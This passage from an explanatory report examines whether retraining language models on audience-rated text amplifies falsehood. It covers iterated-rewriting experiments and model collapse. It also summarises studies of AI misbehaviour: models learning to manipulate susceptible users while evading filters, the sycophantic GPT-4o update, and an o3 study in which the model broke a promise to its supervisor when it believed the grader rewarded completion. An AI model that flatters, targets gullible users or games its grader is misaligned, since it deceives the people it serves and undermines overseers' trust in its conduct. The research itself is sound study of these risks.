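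The researchers next assumed that most users give sensible ratings. In conversations modelled on therapy, only 2% of the users would reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups. Even if nearly all heater owners want the truth, a model that can tell its users apart can therefore still reassure the few who reward it for doing so.

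Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

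Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to give such ratings, and they acknowledged that the ratings do not represent real feedback in every setting. The experiment shows what a model can learn from a small number of bad ratings, but it does not estimate how many real people would give them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using the chatbot each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. A user who is already frightened or angry may be most pleased by a reply that agrees, so sycophancy can produce frightening falsehoods as well as comforting ones.

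OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trained the model by scoring its replies with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how memory and newer data were used. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

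Adding a new signal can have this effect even if nobody lowers the weight of the old one. Suppose replies earn points only for correctness, and a developer then adds as many points for thumbs-up ratings. A pleasing reply with a mistake can now outscore a more accurate reply that would previously have beaten it.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company relied on the positive user results and released the model. The A/B tests were very unlikely to expose the problem because they measured approval, which the new signal also rewarded.

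By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, let volunteers try early versions, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

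The episode is the closest thing to direct evidence that ratings from a mass audience can make a model more sycophantic. But OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs signal. It also withdrew the model within days, before the problem could accumulate over several generations.

### Pleasing whatever gives the score

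A model that flatters may have learned only a fixed habit, such as opening with a compliment. More worryingly, it may have learned to work out what its grader wants and supply it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that did not include safety training.

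They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, including articles and memos, about what the automated grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leaders wanted. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while the leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave the copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool but needed it to finish.

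A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test involving falsified reports showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning apparently made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about its grader.

The grader was a program, so the experiment does not measure how models respond to readers. Late versions of the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over users' preferences, for instance in coding style. A model like this would flatter people only if flattery earned a higher score. If the score came from audience ratings, though, the model might adjust to what the audience liked even on subjects its training had not covered.

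Højmark and colleagues cite similar signs in a commercial model. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8 and found internal traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

### Sycophancy and overconfidence in 2026

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, October 2026) reports measurements from 13 versions of open models with seven or eight billion parameters, drawn from five families including Llama and Qwen. It compares base models, trained only on ordinary text, with later versions also trained on example answers and ratings.

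After a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers. The released chat models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they were least confident in, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. When the reply instead named a wrong answer, the chat models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases. Qwen2.5 was the most selective, usually keeping the answers it was most confident in.

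The later versions were also overconfident. The released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 0.89 and 1, well above their actual accuracy. On most of the tests, training after the base stage had raised this confidence far more than accuracy. A chat model that sounds sure of a wrong answer can still abandon a correct one when the user objects.

These models date from around 2024 and are much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to those systems. The models also answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

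Researchers are still working out how to define sycophancy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined three proposed kinds in 948 situations involving social pressure. The replies were so similar that a text classifier identified the kind only 57.8% of the time, but the three kinds were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity. A fix for one kind might therefore leave the others in place. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, pointed out that researchers measure sycophancy without studying how people perceive it. Perception matters for audience selection because users who notice flattery may dislike it and rate it lower.

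### Hired raters, example answers and mass audiences

Much of the evidence comes from paid raters, simulated users and automated graders. If sycophancy comes from them, or from the example answers that teach a model to follow instructions, ratings from a mass audience might add little to it.

Paid raters are probably not the whole explanation. The crowd-workers in Sharma's study judged replies to other people's misconceptions, so they had no pride at stake, but they still sometimes chose flattery. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that people rating replies to their own prompts would favour agreement more strongly, because they are more likely to share the mistaken belief. If so, ordinary users would be worse judges than paid raters.

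Wen's results offer a partial check, since Chatbot Arena visitors rate replies to their own prompts. Training on their votes raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 23.5 percentage points, about the same as the 24.1 points from training on judgments of arguments. The weakness is therefore not limited to hired raters. The visitors' votes were also no more harmful, at least on reading questions where agreement with a user's beliefs was not at issue.

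The objection about example answers has better support. Tülu models were most likely to give in when challenged after training on example answers, and later preference training reduced this tendency. In OLMo models, it increased at every stage. Preference training can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, and sycophancy can appear without it. The example answers may still reflect earlier ratings, because developers often take some of them from existing models, as OpenAI does.

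Part of this tendency to agree with people appears before fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues found that even base models shifted towards an answer that someone suggested before the question, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. A retraining loop would therefore start with a model that already defers to people, whatever its audience later rewards.

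## The view that the model's own habits prevail

A model enters a retraining loop with habits that no audience has yet rewarded. These include deference, a usual length, a usual level of confidence and a usual way of presenting disagreement. On this view, the habits return each time the model rewrites a text and eventually shape it more than readers' choices do. The typical falsehood would then be a calm, tidy statement that is simpler and more certain than the evidence supports.

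The case is strongest where models rewrite a text several times before anyone reads it. One model might condense the heater report for a news agency, another might shorten the agency's story for an app, and a third might use the app's version to answer a question. The reader rates only the final answer, without seeing the earlier versions, and so cannot choose a detail that the first model dropped.

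### Why the starting point can stop mattering

A mathematical result explains how a model's habits could prevail over the original text. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies chains in which each learner forms a belief from the previous learner's output, then produces output for the next. The paper is about languages, but its mathematics applies to any set of competing hypotheses.

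Their learners start with a prior, which gives the probability of each hypothesis before they see any data. They then update it with Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d).

Here h is a hypothesis, d is the data the learner sees, and P(d) is the probability of those data averaged over all hypotheses. The posterior, P(h | d), is the updated probability of h. Each learner adopts a hypothesis at random with probability equal to its posterior, so if a hypothesis has a posterior of 70%, the learner adopts it 70% of the time.

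Suppose each writer in a chain believes either that a medical finding is established or that it is tentative, and that the prior for "established" is 60%. Writers who think the finding is established state it plainly 80% of the time and hedge 20% of the time. Those who think it is tentative do the reverse. Each writes one sentence, which is all the next writer sees. After a plain sentence, the posterior for "established" is

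(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 86%.

After a hedged sentence, it is about 27%.

If the first writer thinks the finding is tentative, the second has a 39% chance of thinking it established, the third 53% and the fourth 57%. If the first writer thinks it established, the chances are 74%, 65% and 62%. Both chains approach the prior of 60%. The first writer may have had excellent evidence, but it reached the others only through a single sentence, while the prior influenced every writer directly.

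The proof relies on the prior reproducing itself. If 60% of writers think the finding is established, 56% of their sentences will be plain and 44% hedged. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by those proportions, is again 60%. A standard theorem about random processes shows that the chain approaches this balance from any starting point, provided that writers can move from either belief to the other.

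The result requires that all the learners have the same prior, know how often each belief leads to each kind of sentence, and see only their predecessor's output. It also requires some noise or overlap, so that a believer in one hypothesis sometimes produces what a believer in the other would. With less noise the chain takes longer to reach the prior, and with no noise or overlap it repeats the first belief forever.

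The result also depends on the writers choosing their beliefs at random. If they always adopted the more probable hypothesis, they would believe whichever sentence they read, and the chain would settle at 50% instead of 60%. With a prior of 85%, every writer after the first would think the finding established, even after reading a hedged sentence. The prior can therefore lose its influence or determine the outcome entirely. Griffiths and Kalish noted that gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, can resemble choosing the single best hypothesis. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites later work that found similar dynamics in learners that used gradient methods, so drift towards a learner's biases does not require perfect Bayesian reasoning, even if the exact result does.

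Michael Kalish and colleagues tested the prediction on people in *Iterated Learning* (2007). Each participant learned how one quantity depended on another from the previous participant's answers. Within four generations, participants gave answers in which one quantity rose steadily with the other, whatever relationship the first participant had seen.

Outside evidence can prevent this drift. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes an experiment in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games, each leaving a message for the next. Performance improved along the chain. Unlike the writers in the example, who never see the medical evidence, the players could test each message against the game.

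Griffiths and Kalish's model has no audience, but one is easy to add. Suppose readers are twice as likely to pass on a hedged sentence as a plain one, and the next writer does not correct for this preference. The share of writers who think the finding is established then settles at 50%. If readers prefer plain sentences by the same margin, it settles at 69%. Even if readers pass on only hedged sentences, 27% of writers think the finding is established. The prior limits the audience's effect but does not cancel it, so the mathematics does not support the claim that text ends up in the same place whatever readers like.

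### A hundred rewritings by Gemini

Ghafouri and Ferrara looked for such habits in Gemini 3 Flash. At each of 100 steps, they gave a fresh copy of the model a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. In an extra step at the end, they asked the model to share the result with a human reader. They ran 100 chains for each condition.

The researchers began with a 195-word news article about a city that planned to spend $4.7 million on its libraries, and tracked 26 facts in it. On average, 8.8 survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps, after which the number levelled off. The text shrank to about 50 words, mainly because the model deleted details without replacing them. The city's name survived in every chain, but hedges and quotations typically disappeared within three steps. The rewrite for a human reader recovered almost nothing because the model no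 longer had the original.

All these chains started from the same article, so they can't show whether different texts converge. To test this, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners and weight. In the most cautious version, the link was speculative, while in the most extreme, weight loss was a "biological certainty". On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, they were all near 4.4, with 0.6 points between the highest and lowest averages.

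A moderate tone is accurate only when the evidence is moderately strong. Used by default, it will understate a well-established result and overstate a guess. The experiment did not compare any version with the evidence on sweeteners, so it measured the loss of differences in certainty, not the number of errors.

Another passage set out three perspectives on how organisations should use personal data, attributed them to people who disagreed, and stated that every approach had costs. Over the chain, talk of pillars, dimensions and principles tended to replace phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes". An average of 0.91 of the three perspectives survived, and the share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100% to 59%. The final texts tended to present the dispute as a topic with several components, and a reader might not realise that anyone disagreed. They rarely argued for one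 side.

The first of these figures probably exaggerates the loss, because a perspective counted as present only if the text contained at least two keywords from a list. A faithful paraphrase that used different words would have been counted as missing. But a language model's ratings of the whole text also showed a shift from viewpoints to frameworks, from 1.33 to 3.29 on a five-point scale.

The last passages were social media posts about leaving a job and moving to a new city, each written to express a different emotion. A language model judged which emotion was strongest after the 100 rewrites, and again after the rewrite for a human reader.

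| Emotion in the original post | Still the main emotion after 100 rewritings | After the rewrite for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Disgust had fallen to 16% by the tenth step, and most of the disgusted posts ended up hopeful. Almost all the anxious posts stayed anxious through 100 rewritings for other agents, but more than half became hopeful once the model addressed a person. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggested that the model had learned to treat positivity as part of helping people. They did not test this explanation, and they used only one post for each emotion.

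### How a claim can lose its hedge in a moderate text

Deleting words can remove hedges, as in the library article, and can also make extreme claims more cautious, as with the claims about sweeteners. If the model drops "might" from "Sweeteners might help with weight control" or "undeniably" from "Sweeteners undeniably help with weight control", the result is the same: "Sweeteners help with weight control". Both changes move the text towards the middle of the assertiveness scale, but only dropping "might" makes the claim firmer.

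A score for a whole text also averages over its sentences. In the library article, a councilman warned that the budget was "likely to increase". A rewrite could state this forecast as fact and tone down a boast elsewhere, leaving the average unchanged. Someone who checked only the overall tone would miss the false certainty about the budget.

Some of the final sweetener texts contained hedges. Their average score was 4.4, only slightly above that of an original version with words such as "typically" and "generally". These words make a text sound careful, but readers can't tell from them which claim is weak. For example, replacing "one small study found a benefit" with "studies typically show a benefit" hides how limited the evidence is.

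### What readers made of the final texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited about 200 people for each topic and showed them either the originals or versions that had passed through the whole process. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, and readers of the final version 42%. Most readers of the final version still knew the cost and the level of public support, but only 2% knew how many jobs the project would create, and 1% could name the councilman who voted against the project. Readers of the final version also rated the article less informative, so some of them seem to have noticed something was missing.

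Readers found the final versions of the sweetener texts more credible than the originals and thought their level of confidence was more appropriate. On a seven-point scale, the average credibility rating rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a cautious original and from 3.42 to 4.31 for an assertive one. The loss of facts was measured in different texts, so these ratings don't show that the readers who had lost the most facts were also the most trusting. The assertive original may also have been hard to believe because it was absurdly overstated, in which case toning it down improved it.

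Raters were more willing to share the final version of both sweetener texts, and for the cautious one the average rose from 3.19 to 4.20. If readers clicked and shared as they said they would, they would reinforce the model's default. But people found emotional posts less genuine after the posts had passed through the chain, and were less inclined to like them. Audience selection may therefore reinforce the model's habits in scientific summaries but work against them in personal stories, where it could favour the drafts that had kept their feeling.

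### Attractors in six models

The results from Gemini might be peculiar to that model. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) compared six somewhat older models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. They started with 20 texts written by people, including scientific abstracts. In each 50-step chain, the model either rephrased the text, wrote a new one inspired by it, or continued it. The researchers tracked toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

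They then estimated where each property was heading by fitting a line that related its value at the end of a chain to its value at the start:

final value = a + b × initial value.

If b is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the length towards a fixed point at a / (1 − b), which the researchers called the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − b. For example, if a = 800 characters and b = 0.2, a text of 2,000 characters would end the first chain at 1,200 and a second at 1,040, while a text of 500 characters would grow to 900 and then 980. Both lengths approach the attractor at 1,000, whose strength is 0.8. With a strength of 1, the initial length would make no difference.

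Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense, but even a very weak pull counts, so comparisons between them are more informative. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and it quickly fell close to zero. Attraction was stronger when models continued a text than when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. An extra experiment that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed confirmed this pattern. Open-ended tasks also moved the attractor towards more positive text.

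This matters for a retraining loop because a chatbot has far more freedom when it writes a post from a short request than when it rephrases a report, so its habits should have the most influence where it has the least source material. But none of the four properties measures accuracy, and a text can become politer, shorter and easier to read without becoming less true.

The first rewrite was also a poor guide to later ones. On one task, Mistral-7B looked less toxic than Llama3-8B after the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B was much less toxic.

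The results differed by model. On average, for example, texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. In some cases, repeated rewriting may never settle into a stable result. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found that repeated rephrasing or translation could end in a small set of recurring sentences or keep producing new ones, depending on the starting sentence and on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words.

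Fine-tuning can move an attractor. Perez and colleagues compared base versions of two models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, and found that the fine-tuned versions drifted towards shorter but more difficult text. Fine-tuning also strengthened the pull away from toxicity. A model's habits therefore partly reflect what earlier raters and developers wanted, and a later audience could change them again. Training on predicted hearts, for instance, made the replies of Meta's chatbot bubblier. The experiments with fixed models show what happens between training runs, but not whether a habit will survive training that rewards something else.

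### Why the ChatGPT chains looked different

In the 2023 experiments by Acerbi and Stubbersfield, ChatGPT was more likely to keep threats and bad news than other information. This result and the drift towards calm, positive text can both hold, because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which pieces of information remained, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara judged the emotion of a whole post. For example, a summary can keep the statement that a shoe's strap may sprain an ankle and still sound calm.

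Gemini did not remove every mention of danger either. In another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, a text gave four arguments for and against letting a controversial speaker appear at a university. The argument about violence and physical safety was one of the two that survived best. Readers of the final version rated safety as more important than readers of the original did, with an average of 4.43 out of 5 compared with 4.00. This fits the threat bias in ChatGPT better than it fits a general tendency to play down danger.

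Chain length explains little of the difference. ChatGPT's chains had only three steps, but most of the slant appeared in the first step. In Gemini's chains, anxiety was still the main emotion in every post after ten steps, so a shorter experiment would have shown even less muting of fear. The material may matter more, because a shopper needs warnings and someone reading about a friend's career change doesn't.

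Newer models seem to preserve meaning better. In *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 perform the same task, passing stories along chains of 15 agents. Human judges found that the meaning had changed in 45.5% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 9.5% with GPT-4. This is the cleanest comparison of model generations among these experiments, but it does not show whether GPT-4 kept more warnings or more good news.

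Safety training is a plausible cause of the calmer tone, but the tone may also come partly from the choice of ordinary training text, before any training on safety or human ratings. In the experiments by Perez and colleagues, base models were already drifting towards levels of positivity similar to those of the fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning did not clearly change how positive the texts became.

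A model's apparent habit of shortening texts may also come from the researchers' instructions. The researchers asked ChatGPT for a summary and Gemini for the important parts, and both requests encourage leaving things out. When Liu and colleagues asked for a paraphrase instead, the messages became longer.

### How far the instruction creates the result

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) tested this by repeating Liu and colleagues' experiment with different instructions. Liu's team had told agents to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". The new study ran 100 chains of GPT-3.5 with that phrase, 100 without it, and 100 with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible. It measured how closely each version of the message matched the original in meaning.

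The chains lost meaning significantly faster without the request for accuracy. Their decline did not differ significantly from that of chains with a request for inaccuracy (p = 0.079), but this result is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to conclude that a neutral instruction is as harmful as a request to distort. The finding about accuracy is much firmer, since only a few words in the prompt had changed.

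The study is part of an audit of 576 simulations in which language models interact as members of a society. It mainly examines whether such simulations reveal anything about people. Six recent models judged whether each simulation's prompt steered the agents towards the expected outcome, and on average they judged that about half of the prompts did.

In a retraining loop, a model's default depends on what someone has asked it to do. Gemini's 8.8 surviving facts came from one model following one instruction, and a prompt that demanded every figure, source and hedge might preserve far more. This weakens the claim that drift is unavoidable. Drift can still do harm, though, because a company may use the same careless prompt for millions of summaries, changing them all in the same direction whatever readers think of the results.

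### From habit to falsehood

Suppose the heater report also states that a faulty thermostat may be to blame, that an engineer's tests support this explanation, and that the manufacturer blames misuse. Rewriting could distort this material in four ways.

The model could make a tentative claim plain by stating as fact that a faulty thermostat causes the overheating. This distortion, false certainty, has the most support because hedges vanished quickly from the library article and all the cautious sweetener texts became more assertive. But the evidence covers little material. The library article contained only two hedges that the researchers tracked, and the sweetener texts were all versions of one passage.

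A later version could also turn a disagreement into a tidy framework. It might explain that heater safety depends on components, use and maintenance, which is true but hides the fact that the regulator and the manufacturer disagree about the cause. Readers of the rewritten passage on personal data were less likely to think it presented several perspectives fairly, and they felt they understood the issue less well. This evidence again comes from a single passage, although the separate text about the university speaker also seemed much less balanced after rewriting.

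Dropping the engineer's tests would remove the source that lets readers judge the claim. The omission misleads readers when it makes one side's opinion look like fact, as when "the manufacturer blames misuse" becomes "misuse can cause overheating". It also makes errors harder to correct, because the next writer won't know whom to ask.

The fourth prediction is that warnings become muted. A model might replace the risk of fire with advice to enjoy the heater safely. Readers would then underestimate the danger, whereas the alarming summary that won the most clicks exaggerated it. Gemini's hopeful rewrites for human readers make this prediction plausible, but a worried post about a new job is very different from a hazard report. The safety argument survived, as did the threats in ChatGPT's summaries, which suggests that models are more likely to soften a warning's tone than to remove its content.

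## The view that readers and developers keep falsehood in check

Sceptics argue that readers and developers remove falsehoods before many build up, even if readers like alarm and praise and models drop hedges. Suppose that in each round of a retraining loop, 5% of the accurate texts on a subject pick up an error, while readers or developers remove 20% of the faulty texts and accurate ones replace them. The share of faulty texts rises until the two flows balance, at 5 / (5 + 20), or 20%. If readers and developers remove only 1% of the faulty texts each round, the share climbs to 83%. The dispute is therefore largely about how quickly correction works and which falsehoods it misses.

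### Vigilant readers

People depend on what others tell them, which exposes them to mistakes and lies. If listening usually did more harm than good, they would do better to stop. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argued that people have a set of mental mechanisms that keep communication worthwhile despite this risk. Their paper, *Epistemic Vigilance*, is named after these mechanisms.

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote that paper, later reviewed the experimental evidence in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) and concluded that these mechanisms work well. People compare a message with what they already believe, adjust their trust to the source's competence and goodwill, and evaluate the arguments. Someone who has owned heaters for decades may doubt a claim that thousands of homes are at risk, especially if it comes from a company that sells a rival product.

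This is compatible with Fessler and colleagues' finding that people believe warnings slightly more readily than good news, since someone with this mild preference could still reject most implausible warnings.

Even vocal flat-earthers keep the idea apart from the rest of their lives, according to Harkness (2020) in an UnHerd article about Mercier's work. A false belief that people rarely act on may do them little harm, so flat-earthers may be a weaker counterexample to this view than they seem.

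Vigilant readers may not believe a false article, but their clicks can still help select it as training data for the next model, because someone who opens a flat-earth article for a laugh adds the same click as a believer.

### The cost of sharing a false story

People who doubt a story may also hesitate to pass it on, because their friends would think less of them. Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020) tested this in *Why do so few people share fake news?*, using four online experiments with Americans. They defined fake news as fabricated stories that look like news reports.

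In the first experiment, 1,040 participants saw three or four stories from an invented news outlet or an acquaintance on Facebook. The stories were all real, all fake, or all of one kind except the last. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how reliable the source was and how likely they were to pay attention to it in future. The second experiment repeated this with political stories and 1,532 participants. The table gives the changes in the combined rating.

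| Stories | Trust lost through one fake story after three real ones | Trust gained through one real story after three fake ones |
|---|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Favouring the participant's party | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Favouring the other party | 0.99 | 0.06 |

A fake story lowered participants' trust in a source more than a real story restored it, and the drop was just as large when the fake story favoured their own side. Only sources with no fake stories earned ratings similar to those of mainstream media.

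The other two experiments asked people how much they would want to be paid to share a story: nothing, $10, $100, or at least $1,000. For the typical politically neutral fake story, 66% of the 469 participants in the third experiment wanted money. They asked for more to share a story from their own account than to have an anonymous account post it, which suggests that reputation was part of the reason.

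The fourth experiment, with 142 participants and stories about COVID-19, included real news for comparison. On average, 71% wanted money to share a fake story, but 56.5% also wanted money to share a real one. Much of the reluctance was therefore about sharing any story, and falsehood added roughly 15 percentage points. Participants also only stated their intentions and did not have to post a story.

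A more basic limit is that the researchers chose fake stories that people found implausible. In a pre-test, these stories had an average accuracy rating of 2.35, compared with 4.16 for the real ones. The experiments therefore show what happens to people who share falsehoods that others can recognise. The heater summary that leaves out "four of 20,000" looks like ordinary news, and people who shared it would probably not lose anyone's trust. Clicks and thumbs-up ratings are usually private, so concern for reputation has little effect on them either.

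Concern for reputation can increase the spread of fake news. *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback* (Asako, Kamijo and colleagues, 2026) models people who receive likes or negative comments on what they share. It predicts that people with unreliable sources learn to stop sharing, but that fake news spreads more when people share to look well informed than when they care about accuracy.

Outright fabrications seem to be rare. Altay and colleagues cite estimates that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet, and that 0.1% of Twitter users shared 80% of the fake news there during the 2016 election. But if a developer counts shares instead of the people sharing, a few very active users can supply most of the audience signal. The estimates also leave out exaggerations and misleading omissions, which the experiments described so far produced much more often than fabrications.

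### Model collapse

The best-known argument that errors build up over generations of models concerns training and does not involve an audience. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose information about the original data, starting with rare content. Eventually the output can become nearly uniform and bear little resemblance to the original data.

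Chance alone can cause the first stage. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 safety reports concern an unusual fault, and each model writes 1,000 reports to train the next. A batch has about a 14% chance of containing no report of the fault, in which case no later model can learn about it from the chain. Larger batches make such losses rarer but cannot rule them out.

The researchers tested this with OPT-125m, a very small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated this for several generations. When they kept none of the original articles, later models became worse at predicting real text and wrote passages the first model would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When each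 round included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

Developers would notice the jackrabbits, but they might not notice that a model has stopped mentioning a drug's rarest side effect, and a patient could conclude from the omission that the drug is safe. Lost variety becomes a distortion when readers expect a complete answer.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most of these experiments discarded the previous data in each round, whereas on the real web new text joins the old. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write the same number of new stories, and compared two ways of training the next model. The models' error in predicting held-out stories rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old, but stayed level or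 fell when the researchers kept the old stories and added the new ones. Training on a larger set of purely machine-written stories slowed the increase in error but did not stop it, so the benefit of keeping the old stories did not come from quantity alone.

They also proved the difference for a simple linear model, which predicts a number from several features. Let C be the average error of the first model, which was trained on real data. After n rounds, the average squared error is

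C × n if new data replace the old, and

C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if data accumulate.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10C with replacement and 1.55C with accumulation. With accumulation, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the data, so its random errors move the model a tenth as far and add a hundredth as much to the squared error.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, including rising average error, vanishing rare content and invented content. Researchers could therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In the Wikipedia experiment, for instance, the error levelled off at between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. Someone who defines collapse as endlessly growing error would say the models had not collapsed, even though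 the later ones produced invented content.

Schaeffer and colleagues predicted that average error would not grow out of control under realistic conditions, because developers keep real text and improve their filters. But they expected some rare content to disappear and could not say how much. An experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues on pictures of faces shows that rare content can disappear even when data accumulate. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but lost details such as glasses. Average error can stay low despite such losses because rare content contributes little to it.

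A limit on error also doesn't rule out all harm from synthetic data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can still be worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This is consistent with the result about accumulation, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

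### Random errors and steady preferences

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on their models' unfiltered output and left filtering by people to future work. The errors in their proof are random, so they push the model in different directions and partly cancel, but an audience that prefers alarm or flattery pushes it in the same direction every time.

The linear model can be used to compare the two. Suppose that, after the first round, every new batch leans by an amount b in one direction compared with the model that wrote it. If the data accumulate, the total lean after n rounds is

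b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

This comes to 1.9b after ten rounds and 4.2b after a hundred, and it keeps growing without limit. If new data replaced the old each round, it would be 9b and 99b. Keeping the old data therefore slows a steady bias a great deal but never stops it. Larger batches don't help, because they reduce chance errors but record the audience's preference more precisely.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, showed mathematically that a model retrained only on outputs that users pick converges on whatever users rate highest. Adding real data in every round limits this drift but does not remove it. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, found that enough reference data gives the loop a single stable outcome, even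 if users' tastes change. That outcome can still contain falsehoods, because neither proof depends on users preferring the truth.

### How much AI text reaches training

The sceptics' case is stronger if little of the text that audiences select ends up in training data. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. They estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, and that this share had grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025.

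Other methods give very different figures. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues put the share for English-language pages alone at 33%. Unlike the Pew team, they corrected for AI detectors' mistakes, but a threefold gap is a reason to treat any single number with caution.

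AI text is less common on prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites in the web's network of links and on 27.5% of pages from the least central ones. A developer who favours well-linked sites would therefore collect less AI text.

Search engines seem to have a similar effect. *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* by the marketing agency Graphite looked at Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. AI had written 14% of the articles in the results but only 7% of those in first place. Graphite puts its detector's false positive rate at 4.2%, so the true share in first place may be nearer 3%. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), AI's share of new articles has stayed at around half since early 2025. Graphite suspects that publishers lost interest in AI articles because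 they rank poorly, but it has not tested this.

Neither links nor search rankings measure accuracy, and established sites may rank higher because they are older and better known. The surveys also don't trace which AI-written pages became popular and then passed a developer's filters. Dilution on the web offers no protection when a developer trains directly on ratings or selected replies, as Meta does, because what the audience favors then determines what the model learns.

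### Filters, other objectives and lost customers

Developers can intervene in those cases too, as Meta did when it filtered its comparisons and combined predicted hearts with other scores. A false but popular reply then scores higher overall only if it gains more on approval than it loses on the other scores.

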